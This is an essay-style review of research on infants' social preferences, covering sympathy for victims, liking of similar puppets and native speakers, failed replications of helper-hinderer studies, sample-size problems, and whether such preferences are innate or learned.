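Babies' lack of concern about harm to a rabbit with different tastes from theirs would be less interesting if they were indifferent to harm in general. Kanakogi, Okumura and colleagues (2013), in *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants*, tested what babies do when they have no reason to like or dislike the victim. They showed 10-month-olds in Japan an animation in which one shape, such as a blue ball, chased another, such as a yellow cube, hit it seven times and then crushed it. Other babies saw the same two shapes move and deform in the same ways without touching.

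When an experimenter then held out a real ball and cube, 16 of the 20 babies who had seen the attack reached for the victim. Nine of the 20 who had seen no contact reached for the shape in the victim's role, so the babies were responding to the attack rather than to how the shapes moved.

Because the babies might only have been avoiding the aggressor, Kanakogi and colleagues added a red cylinder that moved by itself. Ten of 12 babies chose the victim over the cylinder, and ten of another 12 chose the cylinder over the aggressor. The babies were apparently both drawn to the victim and put off by the aggressor.

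Kanakogi and colleagues call this rudimentary sympathy, though they acknowledge that the babies showed no clear concern for the victim and did not try to comfort it. The preference did not appear in looking times. Babies who had seen the attack looked at the victim for 8.2 seconds and at the aggressor for 8.3. Kanakogi and colleagues suggest that some babies may look longer at an aggressor because it is a threat, which is a good reason not to treat a long look as liking.

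If both experiments are right, babies normally hold harm against whoever does it, but dislike of the victim can reverse that. However, Hamlin's team never had babies choose between the thief and the rabbit it had robbed. A baby might prefer the thief to the helper but still prefer the robbed rabbit to the thief, in which case it would still sympathize with victims.

### Why would a baby like a thief?

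Hamlin suggested two explanations to the press, schadenfreude and "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", and both appear in her team's paper. The second requires the baby to take the theft as a sign that the thief also dislikes the rabbit. The team add a third possibility, that the baby feels the rabbit deserves to be punished, and all three could be true at once.

The experiments can't distinguish between these three explanations, because all of them predict that babies will favor the thief. They also predict that babies will be cool toward the helper, because it ends the rabbit's misfortune, spares it a punishment, and is apparently its friend.

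The explanations make different predictions in other situations. Suppose the rabbit's ball rolls away by accident. A baby who enjoys the rabbit's misfortune should enjoy this too, but a baby who is looking for allies learns nothing from it. Or suppose a dog turns its back on the rabbit and leaves the ball alone. A baby looking for allies should like the dog for this, even though the rabbit has lost nothing.

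If babies care about punishment, they should approve more of harm to a rabbit that stole another puppet's ball than to one that spat out a cracker. There is some evidence that babies respond to past behaviour. Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011), in *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*, found that 5-month-olds preferred characters who were nice to others, however those others had behaved, while 8-month-olds preferred characters who were nasty to those who had behaved badly. *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* reports that infants looked longer when someone mistreated a character who had shared things out unfairly than when the victim had shared fairly. However, they may have looked longer only because they were watching a character they regarded as bad.

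Both results involve victims who had done something wrong, and liking green beans isn't wrong. The punishment explanation applies to the rabbits only if babies regard a difference in taste as a fault, or as a sign that the rabbit will behave badly. Hamlin's team note that adults and children expect bad behavior from people who differ from them in trivial ways, but this is still a bigger assumption than the other two explanations need.

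Hamlin told the Yale Daily News that she thought the enemy-of-my-enemy explanation was probably right, and described a way to test it. If babies think the thief is a jerk whose victim they happen to dislike, they should expect him to be mean to others too. If they think he agrees with them about the rabbit, they shouldn't think he is bad in general.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) draws on a similar distinction. Infants who expect someone to keep treating one individual the same way may only be inferring a relationship between the two, but if they expect him to treat new individuals that way too, they may be inferring his character. The paper cites several studies in which infants did expect consistent behavior toward new individuals. This makes it plausible that babies see the thief as mean and like him anyway.

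Researchers who run Hamlin's test would have to choose the babies' age carefully. Woo and colleagues found that 11-month-olds struggled to evaluate characters who behaved even slightly inconsistently. A baby that age who saw the thief rob one puppet and help another might find the show too complicated and choose at random, whichever explanation was true.

The first premise claims that infants approve of harm, and whether that is true depends on which explanation is right. A baby who enjoys the rabbit's loss, or thinks the rabbit deserved it, does approve of the harm in some sense. But a baby who has only worked out whose side the thief is on may have no view about the theft. In that case the premise would be false as stated, even if every number in the table is right. Babies would still side with someone who harms a character they dislike, which is hardly reassuring.

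A baby only had to like one rabbit and dislike the other to choose as it did, so Hamlin's team did not claim that the babies were sorting the rabbits into groups. They think noticing and preferring similarity is likely related to the group biases that emerge later. Hamlin added in the press releases that xenophobia is not an inevitable result.

### Disliking strangers, or only liking familiar people

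Babies who were indifferent to the rabbit should have had no reason to choose a thief over a bystander, so the 14-month-olds' choices look like dislike. However, when Pun, Hamlin and colleagues measured liking and disliking separately for speakers of different languages, they found only liking.

After the experiment in which English- and French-speaking puppets returned or stole a ball, Pun and colleagues ran one without the kind or unkind behavior. They showed 96 infants, about a year old on average, a puppet that talked about a trip to the zoo in English or French, alternating with pictures of fruit (which infants like) or spiders (which they don't). With fruit, the infants took an average of 12.1 showings to lose interest when the puppet spoke English and 19.7 when it spoke French. With spiders, the averages were 15.3 for English and 16.5 for French.

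If the infants had disliked French speakers, French and spiders should have seemed to them to go together, and they should have lost interest in that pairing sooner than in English and spiders. Instead, they took slightly longer. With pictures of broken toys and dishes, they lost interest after 16.9 showings for French and 17.3 for English. The gap was also small for the thefts, and the three gaps do not all point in the same direction. Together, the three comparisons are better evidence against a dislike of foreign speakers than any one of them alone.

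Pun and colleagues checked whether the method can detect negative feelings at all by alternating spiders with broken objects. Infants lost interest after 10.0 showings, compared with 13.7 when broken objects alternated with fruit, so the method can detect that two unpleasant things go together. Another experiment paired the speakers with familiar vehicles or unfamiliar machine parts and found no differences, which suggests that infants weren't simply getting through familiar things faster. A final experiment with smiling faces again favored English, with infants losing interest after 15.2 showings for English and 18.7 for French.

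There are two reasons for caution. First, infants did lose interest in French sooner when it came with spiders than with fruit (16.5 showings against 19.7), a gap that chance would produce about 7% of the time. Pun and colleagues allow that this may reflect a mild negative association, but argue that they had enough infants to detect a real one. With groups of 24, however, they would have detected a difference of half a standard deviation only about 40% of the time. Second, the 96 infants in the final sample were little more than half of those tested, because 43 were excluded, mostly for fussiness, and 33 never lost interest within the 30 showings allowed.

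Naiqi Xiao and others reported in 2017 that 9-month-olds looked longer at sequences that paired faces of their own race with happy music and faces of another race with sad music. They concluded that infants associate other races with negative feelings. Pun and colleagues reply that infants look longer for many reasons, including novelty and complexity, and that nobody has shown that longer looking at such a sequence measures how infants feel about a group.

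Babies seemed to dislike a rabbit for its taste in food, but not a puppet for speaking French. The methods differ, and either result could be wrong, but the situations differ too. The rabbit said "yuck" to the food that the baby had just picked, whereas the puppet speaking French wasn't disagreeing with the baby about anything. Perhaps babies dislike being contradicted and don't mind difference as such. Researchers could test this with a rabbit that likes a third food, such as carrots, and expresses no opinion about crackers or beans. If babies are happy to see that rabbit robbed, difference alone is enough to make them approve of harm. If they aren't, "harm to those who differ" describes the result too broadly.

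### Preferring, expecting and judging

Liking an outcome, expecting it and thinking it right are different attitudes, but they are easy to conflate in babies, who can't explain themselves. A football fan may be delighted when a rival team's best player is injured, without thinking that anyone ought to injure him. A woman may expect burglars to come from the next town and be horrified by burglary. A judge may think a prison sentence right and take no pleasure in it. The babies who reached for the thief showed a preference, but we can't tell from that whether they expect outsiders to do harm or whether they think harm to outsiders is right.

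The evidence on whether babies expect harm from outsiders is mixed. Pun and colleagues found no sign that infants expect speakers of an unfamiliar language to steal. In *Preliminary Evidence that Infants and Children Use Accents to Inform Relational Expectations* (2025), Lopez Flores, Steele and colleagues were studying a different question but found a hint that infants may connect a foreign accent with harm.

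Over video calls, researchers showed 39 American infants aged 13 to 18 months three animated blobs chatting about the weather. The central blob's two neighbors had different accents, one American and one Chinese, and the central blob shared one of them. The central blob then frowned, shook and cried while its neighbors watched, and the researchers recorded which neighbor the infant looked at first when the crying stopped. Before collecting the data, they had publicly registered their prediction that infants would look first at the neighbor with the same accent as the central blob, because the infants would expect that neighbor to respond to the distress.

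The prediction failed. Infants looked first at the neighbor with the same accent in 30 of 76 trials (39%). Lopez Flores and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 19 in favor of chance, meaning the data were about 19 times as probable if infants had no preference between the neighbors as if they had the predicted preference.

The researchers found a different pattern when they looked at the two accents separately, which they had not planned as a test of this idea. When the crying blob had an American accent, 26 of 37 infants looked first at the neighbor with the Chinese accent. When it had a Chinese accent, infants showed no preference. Lopez Flores and colleagues suggest that infants may have thought the neighbor with the foreign accent caused the crying.

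They argue that an interest in unfamiliar accents can't explain this, because it should have drawn infants to a Chinese-accented neighbor in both versions. But they acknowledge that infants might also be drawn to the odd one out. When the crying blob was American, the neighbor with the Chinese accent was both unfamiliar and the odd one out. When the crying blob was Chinese, one neighbor was unfamiliar and the other was the odd one out, so the two attractions could have canceled. That would produce the same results without infants blaming anyone. In a conference abstract, Lopez Flores, Steele and Thomas propose testing whether it matters what the central character does, which it shouldn't if infants are just interested in the character who is left out.

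Older children can answer questions directly, so the team asked 87 children aged five to eight about similar blobs. Of the children whose parents had American accents, 16 of 22 said that the neighbor with the Chinese accent had made the American blob cry. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. But the researchers could make 16 comparisons (four questions, two versions and two groups of children), so chance alone would produce about one such result. The children did not consistently expect blobs with the same accent to be friends, and Lopez Flores and colleagues urge caution about the small samples.

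They also cite firmer evidence from older children. Marjorie Rhodes found that children as young as three expect people to help members of both their own group and other groups, but are more likely to expect harm between groups than within them. A child could expect this harm and still disapprove of it.

Researchers have even less evidence about whether babies think it right to harm those who differ. A baby who thought so should object when someone returns the ball, and should expect others to object too, including puppets who like the rabbit. The 14-month-olds did avoid the helper, but they might avoid any friend of a rabbit they disliked. The closest evidence is from 2011, when Hamlin and colleagues found that toddlers direct negative behavior toward characters who have behaved badly, but that is punishing wrongdoers, which most adults would also think right. UBC News wrote that infants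 "condone" antisocial behavior toward those who are different, but to condone something is to accept it despite recognizing that it is wrong. The stolen-ball experiment doesn't show that the babies thought the theft was wrong.

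## How well do these findings hold up when other laboratories repeat them?

The results of the food and stolen-ball experiments would be much more credible if a team outside Wynn and Hamlin's group reproduced them with different babies. One team has tried to repeat the food experiment. Many have tried to repeat the helper-hinderer task, which uses the same method but doesn't involve similarity, and others have tested infants' preference for native speakers.

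### Crackers and beans again

Cruz-Khalili and colleagues ran the food experiment with 44 infants aged 8 to 15 months. They varied whether the food choice came first, and offered each baby the puppets several times rather than once. Twelve babies followed the procedure closest to the original, with the food choice first. Six of them reached first for the puppet that shared their taste and six for the other, whereas 27 of 32 babies in Mahajan and Wynn's original experiment had reached for the similar puppet.

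The repeat is good evidence against a preference as strong as the original one, but with only 12 babies it is weak evidence against any preference at all. If 84% of all babies favored a similar puppet, the share in the original study, there would be less than a 1% chance of six or fewer out of 12 choosing it. If 70% did, the chance would be about 12%, so there may still be a moderate preference.

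Before another 12 babies chose, their parents read a page from the Yale laboratory's website explaining that researchers wanted to see whether babies prefer a puppet who is like them. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues suspected that parents who knew this might unintentionally encourage the expected choice. But ten of the 12 babies reached for the dissimilar puppet. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The paper gives 1.6%, which is the probability of exactly ten out of 12. This was one of several comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. The parents in the first group read the same page after their babies had made three to five choices, and those babies didn't turn to the dissimilar puppet afterwards.

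The other 20 babies chose a puppet before a food, the order in which Mahajan and Wynn had found no preference. Eleven picked the puppet that liked the food they later took. As another test of parental influence, the experimenters falsely told ten of the parents that their baby had already chosen crackers in private. Only three of those ten babies reached for the puppet that liked crackers. Across both orders, 19 of the 44 babies (43%) reached first for the puppet that liked the food they chose.

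The repeat has weaknesses besides its size. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues asked the parents of the 24 babies who chose a food first how often their babies ate the two foods. Nineteen said rarely or never for graham crackers, and 13 said so for green beans. A baby who has never eaten either food probably has no preference that a puppet could share. The original experiment could have the same problem, since researchers rarely ask how often babies eat the foods. But three quarters of Mahajan and Wynn's babies took the crackers, while the 24 babies in the repeat split evenly, so the original babies may have had real preferences that the later ones lacked.

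The studies also differed in setting. Mahajan and Wynn tested every baby in their laboratory, but Cruz-Khalili and colleagues visited 34 of the 44 families at home. Among the 20 babies who chose a puppet first, six of the eight tested in the laboratory picked the similar puppet, compared with five of the 12 tested at home. These numbers are too small to show that the setting mattered. The puppets' lines may have differed too. In Mahajan and Wynn's published video, the puppets name the foods they like and dislike, but in their article they say only "I like that" or "I don't like that". Cruz-Khalili and colleagues followed the article. Naming the foods might make the puppets' tastes clearer, although few 11-month-olds know the words.

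### Babies who keep reaching to one side

Offering the puppets repeatedly showed that many babies tended to reach to one side, which a single choice would have hidden. Among the 20 babies who chose a puppet before a food, 15 reached to the same side on at least four of their five choices, although the experimenter varied which puppet was on which side. A baby choosing at random would do this 37.5% of the time, so we would expect seven or eight of the 20 to do it by chance, and 15 or more less than once in 1,000 experiments. Three of the 20 babies reached for the similar puppet at least four times, about as many as random choice would produce.

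A baby's habit of reaching to one side adds noise to a single choice, but it doesn't by itself create a preference for similar puppets. If the experimenter puts the similar puppet on the left for half of the babies and on the right for the other half, babies who always reach right will choose it half of the time, which pulls the overall result toward 50%. For example, if 60% of babies reach by side and the other 40% always want the similar puppet, 70% will choose it (half of the 60%, plus the 40%).

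This makes Mahajan and Wynn's 84% harder to explain. That result is possible only if at most about a third of their babies were reaching by side, even assuming all the others wanted the similar puppet. Perhaps a baby's first reach reflects what it wants, and the habit of reaching to one side takes over when an adult keeps holding out the same two puppets. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues allow for this possibility and suggest leaving a few minutes between choices. They also note that the puppets were identical except for shirt color, and that infants are more likely to keep reaching to one side when two objects look alike.

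A habit of reaching to one side could also distort the food choice. In Mahajan and Wynn's videos, the crackers are always on the baby's left, so a baby who habitually reaches left would appear to prefer crackers. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues checked their own data for this and found little sign of it. Of the 13 babies in the puppet-first order who took the beans, which were nearly always on the right, only five usually reached right for a puppet.

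Parents may also have influenced the babies' choices. In the 2007 experiment that introduced the helper-hinderer task, the researchers did not ask parents to close their eyes, and 26 of the 28 babies chose the helper. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues report that in later studies, where parents couldn't see the choice, an average of 64% did. But parents can steer a baby toward the right puppet only if they know which one it is. After sessions in which babies first chose a food, only eight of 24 parents could identify the similar puppet, while six named the wrong one and ten didn't know.

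Researchers also have to decide which babies to leave out. A baby may cry, look away, or brush one puppet while staring at the other. If the person who decides whether that counts has already seen which puppet the baby touched, their hope for one result can unintentionally influence the decision. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the rules and the number of babies in advance, and by having someone who doesn't know which puppet is which judge the videos.

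### How many babies it takes

In the first stolen-ball experiment, eight 14-month-olds saw a dog steal a ball from a rabbit whose taste was the opposite of theirs, and all eight chose the thief. If babies chose between the two dogs at random, all eight would pick the same one 2 times in 256 (p = .008). The result shows only that the true proportion of babies who would choose the thief is probably not 50%.

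A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true proportions that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the true proportion of babies who prefer the thief were 63%, the chance that eight out of eight would choose the thief would be 0.63⁸, or about 2.5%. That chance is even smaller for lower proportions, so by convention the interval starts at about 63% and extends to 100%. The result is therefore compatible with anything from just over three-fifths of babies preferring the thief to nearly all of them. For Mahajan and Wynn's 27 out of 32, the interval runs from about 67% to 95%.

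Small samples are also bad at detecting small preferences. The table shows how often a study would find a significant preference if 60% of all babies really favored one puppet. (These are calculations for a two-tailed test at the 5% level.)

| Babies in the study | Choices of one puppet needed for significance | Chance of a significant result if the true figure is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 7% |
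| 32 | 23 | 12% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% |
| 200 | 115 | 79% |

If 60% of babies truly prefer one puppet, a study needs about 200 babies to have a good chance of distinguishing that preference from random choice. Most of these studies tested between 12 and 32. With 32 babies, a result is significant only if at least 23 of them, or 72%, choose the same puppet. If journals publish only significant results, every published study this small will overstate a true preference of 60%. Honest repeats will then nearly always find a smaller preference, even though nobody did anything wrong.

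### Helpers and hinderers in 37 laboratories

Researchers have done far more to check the helper-hinderer task. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, published its replication as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 of them in the analysis. One group watched the usual show with a climber on a hill. The other group saw an inanimate object on the hill instead, which nobody can help or hinder.

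When there was a climber to help, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. When there was only an object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed significantly from chance, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Judging by the percentages, about 300 infants saw the version with the climber. If so, the 95% interval for the preference for helpers runs from roughly 44% to 55%, which would make even a 60% preference unlikely in this task at this age. These figures come from the original article, before the journal published a correction later in 2025.

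The ManyBabies team excluded 451 of the 1,018 infants, or 44%. That is a lot, but the exclusions seem unlikely to have hidden a strong preference unless the excluded infants mostly preferred helpers.

In 2011, Hamlin and Wynn introduced another version of the hill task, in which a puppet struggles to open a box while one character helps and another slams the lid. They reported that 75% of 9-month-olds chose the helper. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015), Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues tried twice to replicate this result, with a different group of experimenters each time. In the first attempt, which followed the original as faithfully as possible, 15 of 24 infants chose the helper. In the second, 12 of 24 did.

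More recently, *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?* (Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues, 2026) repeated the box task in Norway and Java. According to an online atlas of replications, in its entry for Hamlin and Wynn's *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, 58% of 24 Norwegian infants and 57% of 30 Javanese infants chose the helper. Neither result differed significantly from chance. But the 95% interval for the two groups combined is about 43% to 71%, which is compatible with either no preference or a fairly substantial one.

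Nighbor, Kohn, Normand and Schlinger also attempted a repeat in 2017, in which 13 of 20 infants chose the helper first. The last three researchers later worked on the food repeat. Combining all five groups gives 71 of 122 infants, or 58%, with an interval of about 49% to 67%. This is well below the original 75% and consistent with a weak preference, but 122 infants are too few to distinguish a weak preference from none. The evidence against a preference for helpers is therefore stronger for the hill than for the box.

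### The original researchers' replies

One explanation for failed repeats is that testing babies takes skill and newcomers get the details wrong. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tried to rule this out by asking for Hamlin's help. They used animations of the hill task that she and Brandon Woo had made. They tested 24 infants as a pilot, sent her the videos, changed the procedure as she suggested, and began the main experiment only when she confirmed that it was close enough to the original. She suggested, for example, never pulling the board of characters away while an infant was reaching, in case the infant took this as a sign that it had chosen wrongly.

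Sixteen of the study's 32 infants chose the helper. Another 19 dropped out or gave unusable data, five of them because they hadn't paid enough attention to the animations. With those five included, 20 of 37 chose the helper. The journal had agreed to publish the article before its reviewers saw the results, so a null result was as likely to be published as a positive one.

Woo and Hamlin ran the same animations in their own laboratory, and 23 of 32 infants chose the helper, compared with 16 of 32 in the study by Schlingloff and colleagues. If both laboratories were sampling from the same population, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 12% of the time, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Combined, 39 of 64 infants (about 61%) chose the helper. Schlingloff and colleagues also considered whether their infants had seen too little, since each watched only six short events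 and was still fairly interested at the end. But the infants who had lost more interest were no more likely to choose the helper.

In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues argued in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* that babies in the hill task may simply like whichever character they associate with an eye-catching event, such as the climber's happy bouncing after the helper pushes it up. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), which compared the effects of the bouncing and the climber's gaze toward the top of the hill. She concluded that the gaze, which indicates the climber's goal, drove the preference. This would explain why some repeats fail, if their climbers don't make the goal clear, but it can't explain Schlingloff and colleagues' result, because the climber in their animations looked toward the top.

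The most recent reply comes from Woo and colleagues, a team that includes Hamlin. They found that 11-month-olds preferred helpers, and they suggest two reasons why they succeeded where others failed. Their task was a version of the dropped ball, which seems to produce larger effects than the hill and the box, the versions most repeats have used. They also measured how long infants looked, which may be less noisy than a single reach. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the stolen-ball and food experiments used reaching, so those findings become less certain if reaching is unreliable.

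Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian's 2018 meta-analysis combined 26 published and unpublished studies in which infants or young children used their hands to choose between kind and unkind characters. Overall, the children preferred the kind ones. However, Margoni and Surian found signs that studies without a significant result had often gone unpublished. Studies by Hamlin and her collaborators, who had produced more than half of the published work, also reported larger effects than studies by other researchers.

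Hamlin's group could be finding larger effects because it is better at keeping babies attentive and designing clear puppet shows. The difference could also come from unnoticed habits in running sessions or excluding babies, or from parents who had read about the research before volunteering. Schlingloff and colleagues' collaboration with Hamlin is some evidence against the skill explanation, and the two tests of parents' knowledge in the food repeats are some evidence against the parent explanation, though all of these tests were small. Whatever the reason, an effect that only this group has measured is probably smaller than it reported.

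### What this means for the similarity findings

None of the helper-hinderer repeats tested whether infants prefer characters similar to themselves. The characters had no tastes in food and spoke no language that an infant could recognize as its own. A baby could be indifferent to who helps a stranger and still care who likes the same food, so the ManyBabies result doesn't refute Mahajan and Wynn.

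Failed repeats weaken the case for trusting these findings. The 2007 hill experiment and the 2012 food experiment used similar puppets and samples, recorded a single reach from each baby, and found that 93% and 84% of babies chose as predicted. When other laboratories repeated the hill experiment with hundreds of babies, the preference disappeared. That was already a reason to expect a smaller effect than 84% in the food experiment. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues then repeated the food experiment directly and found no effect, with 6 of 12 babies choosing as predicted, compared with 27 of 32 in the original. If both groups had the same underlying preference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The preference for puppets with the same taste is most plausibly either much weaker than first reported or dependent on conditions that nobody has identified, perhaps including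 whether babies know the foods.

The stolen-ball experiment depends more directly on the helper-hinderer task, because the babies had to follow who returned the ball and who took it. If infants often don't notice such events, or don't care about them, it is surprising that the same events produced opposite and nearly unanimous choices when the rabbit's taste in food changed. Infants may care more when they already have feelings about the victim, which would explain the result, but the helper-hinderer replications provide no evidence either way.

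### Native speakers

The preference for native speakers has much broader support, since Spence and colleagues could pool studies from many countries. *Who spoke that language?* (Marcet, Birulés and colleagues, 2024) also describes a successful repeat of the work on infants' looking. Monolingual infants of 3 to 6 months showed the preference, as infants had in Kinzler and colleagues' Boston study, but infants of 8 to 11 months did not.

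Marcet and colleagues tested 156 infants in Catalonia, where most people hear both Catalan and Spanish. About half were growing up with one language and half with both. Each infant watched videos of two women, one speaking Catalan and the other Spanish, and then saw silent pictures of them side by side for eight seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked. The researchers compared how much infants looked at the woman who had spoken their native language, or the language they heard more if they were bilingual, with how much they looked at the other woman.

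Only the 4-month-olds looked significantly longer at the native speaker, spending 55% of their time on her face and 39% on the other woman's. The 6-month-olds looked slightly longer at the native speaker and the 10-month-olds slightly longer at the other woman, but neither difference was significant. In the first four seconds, the 10-month-olds looked more at the woman who had spoken the less familiar language (53% against 40%).

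The absence of a preference at six months in Catalonia is weak evidence against the preference that Kinzler and colleagues found at that age in Boston. The 4-month-olds' preference in Catalonia was only just significant. The evidence that infants of different ages behaved differently fell just short of significance over the full eight seconds, though it was stronger for the first four. The researchers had to exclude 62 infants. The effect is also hard to detect in Catalonia, because even infants from monolingual families there hear some of the other language, and Catalan and Spanish sound more alike than English and Spanish do.

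The 10-month-olds are more interesting, because the infants in Boston and Paris who took toys from the speaker of their own language were the same age. If a longer look meant liking, 10-month-olds would seem to like foreign speakers in Catalonia and native speakers elsewhere. More likely, a long look by ten months often means curiosity about something less familiar. The looking studies therefore can't confirm or undermine the toy experiment. Testing whether infants choose to interact with native speakers requires studies of how they act, such as whom they take toys from.

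### The stolen ball

The evidence that infants approve of harm to those who differ from them still comes from a single article. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues, who review failed repeats of related puppet experiments, mention no independent repeat of its experiments, and none of the other teams described here attempted one. The replies from Hamlin and her collaborators concern helpers and hinderers and do not address this evidence.

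Two studies by other researchers, cited by Schlingloff and colleagues, offer some indirect support. Both used the dropped ball without any difference in taste. One found a preference for the helper in children between one and three years old. The other found a weaker preference at 15 to 18 months, and none in younger infants. This roughly fits the stolen-ball experiment, where the 14-month-olds' choices were much clearer than the 9-month-olds'. These results make it more plausible that a 14-month-old can follow the show, but not that a baby's choice reverses when the victim likes different food.

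Luck is a poor explanation for the result at 14 months. In the second experiment, 28 of 32 infants chose as predicted, and the low end of the 95% interval is about 71%, well above the 50% expected by chance. A flaw shared by both experiments is a more plausible explanation, perhaps in how the experimenters held out the puppets or decided which babies to exclude. Repeating the experiment in the same laboratory would probably reproduce any such flaw.

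## Are the preferences built in or learned?

The second premise of the worry about AI is that infants' favoritism is innate. Even if all the findings are real, a designer who wants to copy what humans are born with has to know whether these preferences are innate or learned. The infants in those experiments had already had months to learn them.

### The case for an inborn tendency

Scarf and colleagues write in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom concluded from their 2007 experiment with the climber on the hill that the ability to evaluate individuals by their interactions is innate. Scarf and colleagues dispute this conclusion. Hamlin was more cautious in a later review, *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, where she wrote that some aspects of the moral sense may be built in, having evolved because groups need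 cooperation to succeed. Her evidence is that infants evaluate others in sophisticated ways before they can talk, when they have had little opportunity for moral learning.

The similarity experiments add another argument, because even a trivial similarity can win a baby over. Wynn and colleagues report that babies favor a puppet that shares even their choice between two colors of mittens. No parent teaches a baby to prefer people with the same color of mittens, so the baby seems to come up with this idea herself. Wynn and colleagues call this preference homophily, or love of the similar.

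They also argue that children start out worse than adults. Researchers asked children under seven to choose between two items each for themselves and another child, or two for themselves and one for the other. Most chose to have more than the other child. Many even preferred one item for themselves and none for the other child to two each, giving up an item to stay ahead. This would be hard to explain if children simply absorbed the values of the adults around them.

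None of these arguments is decisive. Babies learn a great deal without being taught. DeJesus and colleagues point out that a newborn might hear Dutch and English as much alike, but that a baby who has heard one of them for six months can tell them apart. A six-month-old who has been hearing French still might not. So infants can learn to sort speakers long before they can talk.

A baby might also learn that shared tastes matter. Meals are more pleasant when she and her father both want the banana than when she wants the banana and he wants her to eat spinach. After months of such meals, she could expect to have a better time with a puppet that likes the foods she likes. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested, but it is no more speculative than an inborn preference for similar others. However, the only independent replication of the food experiment found no preference for puppets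 that share the baby's tastes.

The children who wanted more than their share were trying to get ahead of every other child, which is different from favoring children like themselves. Wynn and colleagues make the same distinction, between "Me and Everyone Else" and "Us and Them."

### Five-day-old babies

The best way to reduce the role of learning is to test babies who have had almost no time to learn. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Each baby watched two looping animations side by side for two periods of up to a minute.

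In the first experiment, the animations showed faceless gray balls. On one side of the screen, one ball moved up to another, and on the other side, one ball started toward another and then backed away. In the second experiment, a ball tried to climb a slope and slid back twice. Another ball then pushed it to the top on one side of the screen and to the bottom on the other. As a control, other newborns saw versions in which the ball being approached or pushed never moved by itself, so the other ball was only approaching or pushing an object.

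| What the newborns saw | Average time on the friendly event | Average time on the unfriendly event | Newborns who looked longer at the friendly event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| The same with a lifeless ball | 30.6 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| The same with a lifeless ball | 31.6 seconds | 37.5 seconds | 6 of 18 |
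| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time, and all three tests of the social versions had a split that uneven. Learning doesn't easily explain this. A fetus can hear and taste, but it can't see balls on a slope. Newborns do see people approach and move away in their first days, but approaches bring both cuddles and heel pricks, and the babies had very probably never seen anyone help or hinder a climber. Hamlin said in the University of British Columbia's *Kindness counts* that the result could reveal something important about human nature.

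The newborn evidence has limitations. In the second experiment, newborns preferred the helping event only in the first viewing period (27.5 seconds of looking time against 12.8) and looked about equally at both events in the second. The repeat of that experiment had no control, because Geraci was moving to another university and lost access to newborns. All of the babies were White and Italian. The researchers also excluded 27 newborns, 17 of them because they looked almost entirely at one side of the screen, though they had set the exclusion rules beforehand, which makes this less worrying.

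The newborn result also has to fit with the ManyBabies replication, in which older infants showed no preference for the helper. According to Neuroscience News, Markus Paulus, a psychologist in Munich, took the replication to show that there is no evidence for innate morality. That conclusion is too strong if Geraci and colleagues are right. Newborns may look at helping without having a preference strong enough to guide what they reach for months later. Or the newborn result may shrink when other laboratories repeat the study, as the original hill result did.

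Even if the newborn result is completely right, it doesn't support the second premise, because the balls were identical and faceless, so neither was more like the baby than the other. Of all the tendencies in this literature, an interest in friendly behavior has the best evidence at birth, and that is the part designers would want to copy.

Approval of harm to dissimilar others seems to come later. *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants* (Hamlin, 2014) summarizes earlier research as showing that infants prefer helpful individuals by three months, but take the context of an act into account only by eight months. Infants must consider context to approve of a harmful act because of who is harmed. A tendency that appears later leaves more time for learning, although an innate tendency could also mature late.

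### What newborns already know

Newborns prefer their mother's voice and the language she speaks because of what they heard in the womb. They also learn quickly after birth. *The Relative Importance of Language in Guiding Social Preferences Through Development* describes evidence that newborns would rather look at a person who has spoken to them than at one who has been silent.

Even a newborn's response to emotion may depend on experience. In *First Sounds of Emotion* (2026), newborns sucked on a pacifier while they heard happy, sad and neutral speech. Babies whose mothers scored higher on a depression questionnaire sucked more during sad and neutral speech, but not during happy speech. These babies may have heard more flat or sad speech before birth, which would have made it familiar. Genes shared by mothers and babies could also explain the link. But because babies may learn before birth,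 researchers can't assume that everything a newborn does is unlearned. Prenatal learning is a less likely explanation for the results of Geraci and colleagues' experiments, because those relied on sight.

The clearest evidence for learning comes from faces. In 2005, David Kelly and colleagues showed White newborns and three-month-olds pairs of faces from different races. The three-month-olds looked longer at faces of their own race, but the newborns did not. Three-month-old Chinese infants also look longer at Chinese faces, according to *The development of the own-race advantage in school-age children*.

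The three-month delay alone could mean that the preference is innate but takes time to mature. Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues provided better evidence in 2006, which Kinzler and Spelke summarize. Black infants living in Africa, who saw mostly Black faces, looked longer at Black faces than at White ones. Ethiopian infants born in Israel, who saw many faces of both kinds, looked equally at both. The two groups had similar ancestry but different surroundings, so their surroundings probably caused the difference. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* adds that infants who grow up mostly among people of another race show no own-race preference.

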